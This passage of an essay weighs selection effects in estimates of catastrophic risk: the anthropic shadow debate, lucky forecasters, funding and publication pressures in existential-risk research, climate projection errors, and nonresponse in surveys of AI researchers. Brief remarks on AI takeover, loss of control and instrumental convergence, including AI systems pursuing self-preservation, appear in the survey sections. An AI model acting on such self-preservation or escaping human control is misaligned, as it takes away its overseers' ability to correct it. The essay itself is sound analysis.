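where f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form and τ is the average time between catastrophes. If τ were 1 billion years, a region would have only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of lasting until the Earth formed. Using an estimate of f(t) from earlier simulations, they ruled out a τ below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence and below 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence. The natural rate of sterilising catastrophes is therefore at most about one per billion years.

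The physicist Adrian Kent thought the method was wrong for most catastrophes. Kent (2005) explains in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that an asteroid can only destroy a planet that already exists. Every planet therefore has the same chance of lasting 4.6 billion years, no matter when it formed, so we can't infer the risk from its formation date. This is correct, but the objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which would also stop later planets from forming. Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes in their first version.

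They also used their bound to estimate the danger from particle accelerators. They assumed that similar collisions in nature would trigger a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, which puts the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion per year. Kent replied that under more cautious assumptions the factor could be 10 instead of 1,000, and that even 1 in a trillion is not obviously acceptable when all future generations are at stake. The bound doesn't apply to nuclear war, engineered diseases or other dangers that depend on human technology.

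### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the argument to disasters that might or might not kill everyone. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption every million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 have an eruption in that time, and people survive on 50 of them. With the 500 planets that had no eruption, that leaves 550 with observers, and only 50 of those, or 1 in 11, have had an eruption. The true chance is 5.5 times as high as the survivors' records suggest.

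The general formula for this factor is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, where P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance of surviving it. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have no confidence in past frequencies for events that would certainly kill everyone. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that nobody could observe. They think it affects estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares, to the extent that those estimates rely on records from the Earth. The shadow matters less where there is other evidence, such as telescope surveys of nearby asteroids.

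The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks this is a mistake. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he agrees that survivors will tend to have seen unusually few eruptions for any given eruption rate. But he points out that survival is also evidence of a low rate, and shows that the two effects cancel.

His point is easier to see with numbers. Suppose the geological record covers 11 periods of a million years and contains one eruption, which people survived. Compare an eruption rate of 1 in 2 per period with a rate of 1 in 11, keeping the 10% chance of surviving each eruption:

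| Evidence | Which rate it favours | By a factor of about |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all 11 periods | 1 in 11 | 280 |
| Given survival, there was one eruption | 1 in 2 | 4 |
| Both together | 1 in 11 | 72 |

Ćirković and colleagues' correction uses only the second row. An ordinary calculation based on the probability of one eruption in 11 periods, ignoring survival, also gives 72, because once we know how many eruptions there were, the chance of surviving them doesn't depend on how often they happen.

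Defenders of the anthropic shadow might reply that our survival can't count as evidence, since we could not have observed anything else. Thomas answers with a story about Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would be there whether or not life on Earth survived. Jill studies Earth's history, and it seems reasonable for her to count the survival of life there as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything Jill knows about eruptions. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas can't see why that should change anyone's estimate of the eruption rate.

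Thomas also explains why the shadow seems convincing. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet. She learns almost nothing about the diet from the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack. But if she picks ten young people on the diet at random and all of them live to 100, she learns a lot. People who believe in the anthropic shadow treat the Earth like the first group. Thomas thinks this needs an argument, and that on closer inspection the Earth is more like the second.

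The disagreement is therefore about whether to take our own existence as given before looking at the evidence. Tegmark, Bostrom and their co-authors do, and ask what the remaining evidence shows, while Thomas counts survival as part of the evidence. In a universe with enough planets, some observers will exist somewhere however common catastrophes are, so it matters whether the evidence is "somebody survived" or "the Earth survived". Thomas also relies on the principle that, in ordinary situations, people should match their credences to known chances. He admits that some philosophers would instead apply this principle before people know who they are. That choice is closely related to the one behind the doomsday argument.

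Thomas seems to have the better case, because his critics would have to explain why Jack and Jill should disagree. The dispute makes little difference for vacuum decay, since at 95% confidence Thomas's method rules out a τ below 4.5 billion years and Tegmark and Bostrom's rules out a τ below 2.5 billion.

It makes more difference to estimates based on human history. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall calculated in 2019 that if natural hazards had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out our species each year, we would have had only about a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years. They worried that a selection effect might undermine this estimate, since a species may need a long time to become able to study its own past. If Thomas is right, the estimate needs no correction for this effect.

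New dangers have a much shorter record. About 80 years have passed since the first nuclear weapons. Even if survival counts fully as evidence, those years rule out only an annual extinction risk above roughly 4%, with 95% confidence. At the 1.7% a year implied by Russell's remark, humanity would have had about a one in four chance of surviving this long.

### Disasters that leave witnesses

The anthropic shadow can't account for the failure of most forecasts of doom, because most of them did not predict extinction. If half a billion people had starved in the 1970s, billions of others would have been alive to see that Ehrlich was right. The same is true of von Foerster's overcrowded planet. If humanity is certain to survive a disaster, Q is 1 and Ćirković and colleagues' formula gives a correction factor of 1, which means no correction.

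Even for nuclear war, the effect may be small. If a war had a 50% chance of happening and a 10% chance of then killing everyone, the factor would be about 1.06. It would be larger if nuclear winter were more likely to kill everyone. But someone who thinks people would probably survive a war can't also explain the absence of one by saying that nobody would be here to notice.

Russell's 1950 prediction fails on the same grounds. He gave three possibilities: barbarism, world government or human extinction. The first two would have left people to observe them, so if he had been right, anyone alive in 2000 would have been living under one or the other. Neither had happened, so the prediction was wrong even though no one could have observed extinction. His even odds from 1958 are different because they concerned whether the human race would exist at all.

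### The forecaster who gets one right

People also make the opposite mistake of trusting someone because of one spectacular success. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Such events are rare, so people who consider all the available information seldom predict them. People who rely on intuition predict them more often and are sometimes right.

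Suppose there are 80 careful forecasters and 20 bold ones. In a year when a crisis is coming, each careful forecaster has a 5% chance of predicting it. The bold ones predict a crisis half the time, whether or not one is coming. When a crisis happens, four careful forecasters and ten bold ones will have predicted it, on average. About 70% of the forecasters who were right are then bold ones, who cannot tell a crisis year from any other.

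Denrell and Fang tested the idea on three years of professional economists' interest rate and inflation forecasts in the *Wall Street Journal*. One of them, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans manufacturer who couldn't keep up with demand for his $250 jeans. According to Warwick Business School, where Denrell worked, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters in the previous two periods. In an interview reproduced in Marotta On Money's *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2020), Denrell said that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts had the worst overall record "by far".

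The blog Daily Speculations objects that the data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005 and that the measure of success was unusual. Three years is short for studying rare events, since one surprise in inflation could explain many of the correct forecasts. Denrell and Fang also found the effect in two laboratory experiments and derived it from a formal model, so their case doesn't depend entirely on those years. But none of this evidence involves catastrophes, and the model doesn't imply that every successful bold forecaster was lucky. Someone who makes one extreme prediction in thirty years and gets it right is different from someone who makes one every year. A reader needs to see their other forecasts, including the forgotten ones, to tell them apart.

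The same caution applies to people who always predict safety. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% each year, someone who predicts safety every year has about a 60% chance of being right fifty years in a row, even if they know nothing about the danger.

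## Does the literature on existential risk lean towards alarm or reassurance?

We can learn little from one forecaster's record about the many other people who write on existential risk. If most of them lean the same way, a reader who averages what they publish will lean that way too.

Writers on existential risk face conflicting pressures. Institutes and donors who worry about extinction have reasons to produce alarming work, while some journal editors seem reluctant to print it. Nobody seems to have measured which way the literature leans overall. The nearest measurements come from climate science, which is mostly about damage far short of extinction, and they seem to conflict.

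### What a count of papers shows

*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic count of this literature. Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, for documents that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", a broader term that includes disasters that kill a large share of humanity without ending it. In July 2024 the search returned 3,437 documents. About half had few or no references in common with the others, and a program clustered the rest by the references they shared. Jehn and colleagues then dropped the clusters on unrelated subjects (some medical papers use "existential risk" for the danger to a single patient), which left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

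The field is small but has grown quickly, from around 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. In most years about a quarter are mainly about AI, and climate change is a close second. Nuclear war doesn't have a cluster of its own, although fear of it gave rise to the field. Ecosystem collapse and asteroids are also nearly absent. By contrast, a study of the United Nations digital library found that 69% of mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war.

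Some of these gaps come from the search method. Scientists were studying nuclear winter long before anyone used the phrase "existential risk", so a search for the phrase misses most of their work. Jehn and colleagues think asteroids are absent partly because research has shown that a large impact is quite unlikely any time soon. If so, writers lose interest in a danger once it turns out to be small. The remaining papers are mostly about dangers that people still think could be large, so the literature as a whole could look alarming even if every paper in it were fair.

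Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute around 60% of the publications. About three quarters of all authors are men, including the ten most prolific. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger have published the most. A small group wrote most of the documents in two of the clusters, on the field's foundations and on food supplies after a catastrophe. Many of the most prolific authors work or worked at one of four organisations: the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which has since closed. These people read and review one another's work, so the 150 documents published each year represent far fewer than 150 independent opinions.

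Jehn and colleagues did not sort the documents by whether they argue for a higher or lower risk, so their count doesn't show which way the literature leans. They report that most documents in the AI cluster examine its dangers, and they name three that argue the danger is overstated. They also found a large group of critiques of the field among the documents that share few references with the rest, though reference lists missing from the catalogue may explain some of that separation. Still, a reader who follows the footnotes of the best-known texts could easily miss these critiques.

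### People whose job is to find arguments

The forecaster Nuño Sempere thinks a selection effect gives the public more arguments for worrying about AI risk than against it, even if everyone involved is sincere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, employs people to communicate its research, but no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" pays anyone to explain why MIRI is wrong. Sempere compares this to the many medieval proofs of God, which can be explained without a conspiracy. He says strong evidence, such as an experiment or a mathematical proof, would still change his mind, but he gives much less weight to vague arguments.

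An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side, and anyone who looks for arguments on one side has a 10% chance of finding each of them. If twenty people look for reasons to worry and two look for reasons not to, they will find, on average, about nine of the ten reasons to worry and two of the ten reasons not to. The debate would look lopsided to a reader even though the arguments are evenly balanced.

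A MIRI employee who worked on research communications replied that we would also see many arguments if the arguments were good. To discount them, we need to explain how people came to produce them, which their number alone doesn't do. The employee had also published a list of reasons to worry less about AI. Another commenter thought a single post counted for little against everything else MIRI had written. The employee answered that people who believe a risk is very high will have more arguments for it than against it, and that if we distrust them for that, we can never take a high estimate seriously.

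The employee then described incentives towards reassurance. MIRI began as an attempt to speed up AI development, and the employee said its first large donor withdrew after concluding that it had become too gloomy. Machine learning researchers greatly outnumber the people who study existential risk, and they have financial and social reasons to describe their own work as safe. The employee thought that, after decades of debate, selection effects mean only that a reader needs a few more minutes to look up the arguments on both sides.

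The point about counting is right, and it also supports Sempere's argument. If MIRI would have produced many arguments whether or not AI is dangerous, the number of those arguments is weak evidence, just as the number of refutations of the doomsday argument is. The advice to look up both sides is less convincing, because it works only for arguments that someone has written down. In the invented example, eight of the ten arguments against worrying don't exist anywhere yet. How close the real debate comes to this depends on how many capable people have seriously looked for reasons not to worry. Machine learning has plenty of capable people, but the MIRI employee also says that many of them don't discuss the subject at all because they want to seem respectable.

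Selection also affects who joins the debate. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* is a first-person account by someone trained in mathematics and computer science, skills that already offered wealth, fun, respect and power. The only thing left to want was "cosmic significance", which work on existential risk promised. Such a motive doesn't make a belief false, and a programmer who is well paid to build AI has an equally personal reason to believe it is safe. But the programmer is less likely to write papers about extinction.

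### Twenty-eight versions of a critical paper

Most of the field's money comes from people who are already worried. A donor who thinks extinction is very unlikely has little reason to pay an institute to say so. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) lists some of the sums. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI (not all of them existential), $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute began with $10 million from Elon Musk.

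Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes when they wrote the paper. They describe its reception in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. EA is effective altruism, a movement that overlaps with the field and provides much of its funding. More than twenty people reviewed the paper before version 28 was published. Cremer and Kemp had chosen about half of these reviewers because they expected them to disagree. Some reviewers were generous and improved the arguments. Others accused the pair of bad intentions, and a few tried to stop publication, largely because they feared that it would offend donors. Cremer and Kemp write that senior scholars privately expressed the same fear about any criticism of the movement's central figures, and that many people thanked them in private for writing something they would not have dared to write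 themselves.

Several funders answered in the comments. One offered to pay for critical work and gave an email address. Another said that the paper would not count against its authors or their institutions in any decision he made. A third said that whoever had warned the authors about angry funders did not speak for Open Philanthropy. These public promises don't show how anyone has made funding decisions, though they do make retaliation more embarrassing. Researchers who believe that criticism will cost them a grant may still keep quiet, even if they are wrong, and the authors said they didn't know if the fear was justified.

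One commenter gave a simpler explanation for the hostility, that the paper was poorly argued. It covered too much ground, the commenter wrote, and often asserted that there was a case against the dominant approach without making it. Another commenter also found it too wide-ranging. The authors say that reviewers demanded far more proof from them than from people with orthodox views. Nobody has tested that by comparing how the same reviewers treated orthodox papers of similar quality.

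*Democratising Risk* also does not argue that the risk is low, and it begins by calling the study of global catastrophes vital. It criticises what Cremer and Kemp call the techno-utopian approach, which measures a catastrophe by the loss of an enormous, technologically advanced future. They argue that few people share the moral views behind this approach and that it could lead to dangerous policies. The resistance they met is therefore evidence that people in the field protected its main ideas and its income, but much weaker evidence that they would suppress a low estimate of the chance of extinction. Kemp has remained active in the field and co-wrote the review by Jehn and colleagues.

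### Seven rejections without review

A professor of economics describes the opposite problem. He and Klaus Prettner wrote a paper on the economics of "p(doom)", a slang term for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. He says conference audiences liked it, but journals rejected it seven times without sending it to referees. One was *Futures*, whose editors said the topic was outside its scope. This is surprising because Jehn and colleagues name *Futures* as probably the closest thing the field has to a journal of its own.

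Another journal sent the paper to referees but rejected it. The referees complained that its probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support. The professor replies that nobody can measure how often humanity goes extinct, and that the paper's main argument for spending more on prevention holds in most circumstances, even if the probability is very small. One referee also objected that the paper treats an AI takeover as irreversible. The professor makes fun of this by joking about film heroes, but it is a fair question about a model.

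He offers two explanations for the rejections. Economics journals prefer studies with data, and data on AI are out of date by the time anyone analyses them. He also suspects that the idea of extinction frightens editors, who have nothing to gain from publishing a prediction of it because no one would be left to cite the paper if it came true. He worries that if journals publish only modest forecasts, such as a productivity gain of at most 0.66% over ten years, the public will conclude that economists see no existential risk from AI.

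This is one author's account of his own paper, and it reached us through a selection effect. If editors rejected 60% of all submissions without review, whatever the topic, a paper would have about a 3% chance of being rejected this way by its first seven journals. About three in a hundred papers on existential risk would then have this history even if no editor were biased against the subject, and their authors would be the most likely to write about the experience. Someone who replied to the professor had published about ten papers on transformative AI (AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did) after many rejections, and had found it even harder to publish work on surviving a nuclear winter. The professor also mentions that the economist Chad Jones had published a warning about existential risk from AI in a leading journal.

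Editors who find the whole subject too speculative would presumably reject a paper that puts the risk near zero as quickly as one that puts it at 20%. Their rejections would make the literature smaller without tilting it towards alarm or reassurance. But readers tend to find the lack of papers reassuring, because they assume that serious journals would cover a serious danger.

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* gives some sign of its editors' preference. As Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the editorial argued that talk of an AI doomsday distracts from the harm AI already does, encourages an arms race and lets technology executives dominate the debate. It doesn't show that the editors turned papers away.

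### Findings that are too dangerous to publish

Some evidence never reaches a journal because the people who have it think sharing it would be dangerous. True information that could help someone cause harm is called an information hazard.

Withholding dangerous findings probably makes the public record more reassuring. Suppose a team studies ten ways someone might start a pandemic and finds that six would fail and four would work. The team can safely report the six that would fail, but it keeps the other four secret. People outside the team then see only the methods that would fail.

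Secrecy can also protect weak claims. If people say their best evidence is too dangerous to show, nobody else can check it or even confirm that it exists. Good refutations may stay secret too, because explaining why a weapon would fail can help someone fix it.

The post about *Democratising Risk* urges effective altruists to "stop classifying everything as info hazards". In the comments, one person defended withholding some ideas, such as untraceable poisons, weaknesses in the systems that control nuclear weapons, and methods for making a bioweapon that could kill everyone. Another replied that these are instructions, whereas the dispute was about arguments, and that nothing in the paper came close to them. The first commenter agreed about the paper. Distinguishing instructions from arguments helps in most cases, but a detailed argument that an attack would succeed may contain most of the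 instructions for it.

There is no list of withheld findings, so we can't tell how much publishing them would change the literature's balance between alarm and reassurance. They presumably matter most for engineered diseases and hardly at all for asteroids or volcanoes, where knowing more about the danger doesn't help anyone cause it.

### Do climate scientists play down bad news?

Climate scientists have made numerical projections since the late 1980s, long enough for others to check them. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argued that the errors mostly run towards understatement, which it called "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they ask for more evidence before accepting a dramatic conclusion than a dull one. They may also fear that critics will call them alarmists.

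Brysse and colleagues gathered existing comparisons between observations and the projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic sea ice melted faster in summer than any of the models in the 2007 report had simulated. Frozen ground in the far north holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, and none of the IPCC's projections at the time included the release of this carbon as the ground thaws.

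Temperature fits the pattern less well. The rise of 0.33 °C in the 16 years after 1990 was in the upper part of the projected range. The IPCC's first report, from 1990, projected more warming and faster sea-level rise than occurred. Alexis Berg, a climate researcher quoted in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, rejects the idea that the field badly underestimated warming. He says scientists have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

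Several of the comparisons that Brysse and colleagues gathered also use the same measurements from the same few years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. At least one of the comparisons is less convincing now. Brysse and colleagues took the fact that carbon dioxide emissions in the 2000s were following the highest of the IPCC's scenarios as another sign of underestimation. According to *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*, from the progressive watchdog Media Matters, researchers have since moved away from RCP8.5, a later scenario with very high emissions, as their central worst case, because the world has not burned fossil fuels at the rate it assumes.

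A second study, Freudenburg and Muselli's *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge* (2010), tried to measure whether new findings made global warming look more or less serious. They began by observing that industries threatened by a finding hire skilled experts to attack it, while reassuring findings face less scrutiny. Scientists who expect these attacks may become too cautious, which would make the consensus too mild. If so, later research should mostly show that things are worse than the consensus held.

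To avoid relying on the IPCC, Freudenburg and Muselli took their sample of new findings from four American newspapers. Earlier research had shown that these papers exaggerated disagreement among climate scientists, so their coverage should, if anything, have been biased against the hypothesis. They looked at a period when the papers were exaggerating this disagreement and at 2008. In both periods, new findings were more than twenty times as likely to suggest that climate change was worse than expected as that it was milder.

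The ratio is probably too high. A newspaper that quotes a sceptic in every article may still prefer dramatic findings to dull ones, and "worse than scientists thought" makes a better headline than "slightly better". If newspapers were five times as likely to report a finding when it was bad news, the true ratio would be about four to one. Their choices could explain the whole result only if they were twenty times as likely to report bad news. So the result is some evidence that the consensus was too mild, although we can learn little from the size of the ratio.

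*Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) found a tilt in the opposite direction. The study used large language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from all six IPCC reports and ten major American and British news outlets. Each IPCC report has a technical summary, which its lead authors and government representatives use to write a shorter summary for policymakers. Journalists then report on the shorter summary. The study found a shift towards more severe claims at both steps, though the claims stayed within the ranges that the IPCC accepts. For example, if the technical summary gave a range of 30 centimetres to a metre, the next text would tend to stress the metre. The shift was much the same in left-wing and right-wing outlets.

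The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of the IPCC, welcomes this result. But in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, he also warns that the findings are preliminary because the paper is a preprint whose data are not yet available. Language models may also rate the severity of claims differently than people would.

These studies are compatible because they measure different things. Brysse and colleagues compared projections with what happened later, while Galiani and colleagues compared summaries with the reports they summarise. For example, a summary that emphasises a sea-level rise of 2.5 millimetres a year would exaggerate a technical text that projects 2, but would still underestimate the danger if the true figure turned out to be 3.3.

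It isn't clear how much of this applies to existential risk. The IPCC needs many scientists and governments to agree on a text, which probably encourages caution, but a philosopher writing alone doesn't need anyone's agreement. Climate researchers also seldom study the extreme cases that matter most for existential risk. In Jehn and colleagues' climate cluster, only two documents addressed what an existential risk from climate change would be.

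### Which way each kind of publication leans

Specialist institutes probably lean towards alarm, because people who think extinction is unlikely seldom apply to work at them or donate to them. This is a fairly safe inference from how the institutes recruit and raise money, but nobody has measured the effect, and it could be small. People who have studied a danger for years may also be more worried because they know more about it, and staff lists and accounts can't separate that explanation from selection.

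General journals probably lean slightly towards reassurance, mainly because they print little on existential risk. The evidence for this is poor, consisting of an editorial and a few authors' stories about rejections. No one has sent editors papers that differ only in whether they find the risk high or low. In empirical fields, journals' general preference for positive results pushes them towards alarm.

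Journals also publish little scepticism. Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly publications that systematically argue against existential risk from AI, even though such arguments are common in newspapers, blogs and interviews. Jehn and colleagues similarly name only a handful of sceptical papers. Other criticism appears where few risk researchers would look. Grba (2025), for example, attributes bold predictions about AI to vague theory and opportunism in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a paper published at a conference on computation and aesthetics. Sceptics have mostly made their case outside the main journals, so someone who searches only those journals might conclude that sceptics have no case.

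Swoboda and colleagues tried to fill this gap by making the premises of three popular arguments explicit and testing them. One is the distraction argument, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. One of its premises is that such talk has increased investment in AI. They found no evidence for this and think that the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the talk. Even if the distraction argument succeeded, it would not show that the risk is low, because something can be both a distraction and a real danger. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned about the risk, so even this examination of the sceptical case comes partly from the other side, though its reasoning is easy to check.

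**Forums** such as the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum host much of the technical work on AI risk. Jehn and colleagues cite an attempt to collect such work from many sources, which found only a small fraction of it in academic outlets. Most people who read these forums already take existential risk seriously, so the posts probably lean towards alarm. But forums have no referees to keep critics out, and some of the most detailed objections to high estimates appear there, including titotal's simulation and Sempere's argument. Nobody seems to have counted the posts on each side, so this judgement rests on little more than who reads the forums.

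**News media** lean towards the severe end of what scientists say about climate change, if Galiani and colleagues' preliminary result holds up. This is the best-supported of the four judgements, but it may not extend to other dangers. On AI, newspapers have given plenty of space both to people who warn of extinction and to people who call the warnings a distraction, so they seem to favour strong claims in either direction.

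## Who states a probability of catastrophe, and who is missing?

Many of the probabilities that newspapers print about AI come from surveys. In January 2024, news outlets reported that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Only 15% of the researchers invited to that survey had answered it.

Published probabilities of catastrophe come from people who chose to study the risk or agreed to answer a question about it. People who find the risk implausible may do neither. Their absence can completely change the results when the respondents are a self-selected audience, but it probably matters much less in the largest surveys of AI researchers. The wording of the question may affect the results more than who answers it.

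### Sixty-four readers who agree

Agreement among people who have studied the arguments for a surprising claim may tell us very little about whether it is true, the economist Philip Trammell argues in a blog post called "But have they engaged with the arguments?". Defenders of such claims often point out that nearly everyone who has studied the arguments accepts them. But studying a long argument takes time, and people seldom continue once it has failed to convince them. Those who reach the end mostly found every step persuasive, so they will agree with one another whether or not the argument is sound.

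Suppose 1,000 people start reading a three-stage argument for worrying about some catastrophe, and at each stage 60% of the remaining readers find the reasoning weak and give up. That leaves 400 readers after the first stage, 160 after the second and 64 after the third. If those 64 become the experts on the subject, a survey of experts will show 100% agreement with the argument, although 936 of the original readers thought some step was weak.

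A better argument might lose only 40% of its readers at each stage, leaving 216. Those 216 would also all agree, so expert agreement can't help us tell the better argument from the worse one. The share of readers who gave up would help, but nobody records it.

The filter depends on people dropping out without publishing their objections. If 5% of the 936 (about 47 people) instead read to the end and published objections, agreement among people who know the whole argument would fall to 58%. Many critics of the doomsday argument did publish, but someone who gives up halfway through a long report on engineered diseases usually doesn't.

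Worried people can also be missing from groups of forecasters. Suppose 20 out of 100 professional forecasters come to think that a risk is serious, and half of them change careers to work on it. Of the 90 who still forecast for a living, 10 are worried, so the worried share has fallen from 20% to 11%. The ten who left now count as specialists, whom people expect to be worried.

The obvious reply to Trammell is that people who study a subject also learn about it. Nearly all biologists accept evolution, and few people think this is mainly because doubters gave up biology. If the arguments for a risk are good, we should expect people who know them to be more worried.

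*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Those who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them. But Grace and colleagues warn that people may think more about a subject because it already worries them.

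A smaller survey of 111 AI experts has the same ambiguity. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Learning those ideas may make people worry, or people who aren't worried may never look them up. Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. Yet 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 57% must have agreed without having heard of the term, so people can become concerned without following the specialist argument to the end.

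To separate the effect of knowledge from that of selection, we would need people who study the arguments for a reason other than interest, such as being paid to.

### Asking 18,000 researchers

A survey's result can depend heavily on how its respondents were found. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range. The organisers had adapted the question from one that Grace and colleagues put to AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%. The wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys, but the audience's choice to attend presumably explains much of the gap.

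Grace and colleagues tried to avoid selection bias in their survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 they emailed everyone they could find who had published in any of six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered each person $50 and described the subject only as the future of AI progress. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 replied.

Each respondent received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The results are below. The last column comes from the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025).

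| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median answer to the question about control was twice as high, at 10% rather than 5%. The true difference in opinion is probably smaller, because people favour round numbers and the median can easily jump from 5% to 10%. The mean was only about a fifth higher.

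Wording had a much larger effect on dates. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Other respondents, asked the same question about every occupation, gave 2116.

Critics thought the survey's organisers and respondents both leaned towards concern. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has received money from funders who worry about extinction. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part after reading the questions because many took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some questions also required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will exist, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine learning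 researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction.

If many people with Dietterich's views also declined, the published figures are too high. A commenter called lilly on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that many unconcerned researchers had never opened the survey. Others skipped it for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, told Scientific American that she generally ignores emails from strangers who ask her to do more work.

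### If worried researchers answered more often

About 40% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance (38 to 51%, depending on the question). If researchers this worried were three times as likely to answer the survey as everyone else, they would make up only about 18% of all the researchers invited, because dividing the observed odds of 40 to 60 by three gives 40 to 180.

The table shows the result for other ratios and the response rates each ratio would require for 15% of people to answer overall.

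| Worried researchers' chance of answering, relative to others | Worried who answered | Others who answered | True share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10.5% | 21% | 57% |
| The same | 15% | 15% | 40% |
| 1.5 times | 20% | 13% | 31% |
| 2 times | 24% | 12% | 25% |
| 3 times | 33% | 11% | 18% |
| 5 times | 51% | 10% | 12% |

For worried researchers to be three times as likely to respond as the others, a third of them and only a ninth of the others would have to answer an invitation that never mentioned risk. Some people could have guessed the subject from Grace's name or from the links to earlier surveys. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace says that in 2022 she sent invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the response rates were similar. She admits this was not a careful experiment.

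People could also have left once they saw the questions, as Dietterich did. According to the journal version, 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 left without answering anything. Even if none of those 492 were worried, counting them would lower the 40% only to 34%. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished.

AI safety enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply, but only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If all of them were worried and we excluded them, 33% of the remaining respondents would still be worried. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the subject gave a median probability of 5%, the same as the whole group.

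Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found a similar pattern in a 2019 survey with a 20% response rate, in which respondents had fewer citations and were more likely to work in universities. This fits Mitchell's guess that senior people ignore such emails, but seniority made little difference to the probability people gave for an extremely bad outcome. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond, and researchers who had studied there gave a higher median probability of extinction, 10%. Their lower response rate would make the published figures slightly too low.

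None of these differences is close to threefold, but they concern people's careers and locations, and two equally senior researchers in the same city could have opposite views on AI. There is very little direct evidence about the opinions of people who declined. In 2024 Grace invited them to give a reason, and twelve did. Two of them said they wanted, among other things, to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. If a sixth of all nonrespondents refused for such reasons and were not worried, and the rest resembled the respondents, 34% of researchers would be worried instead of 40%.

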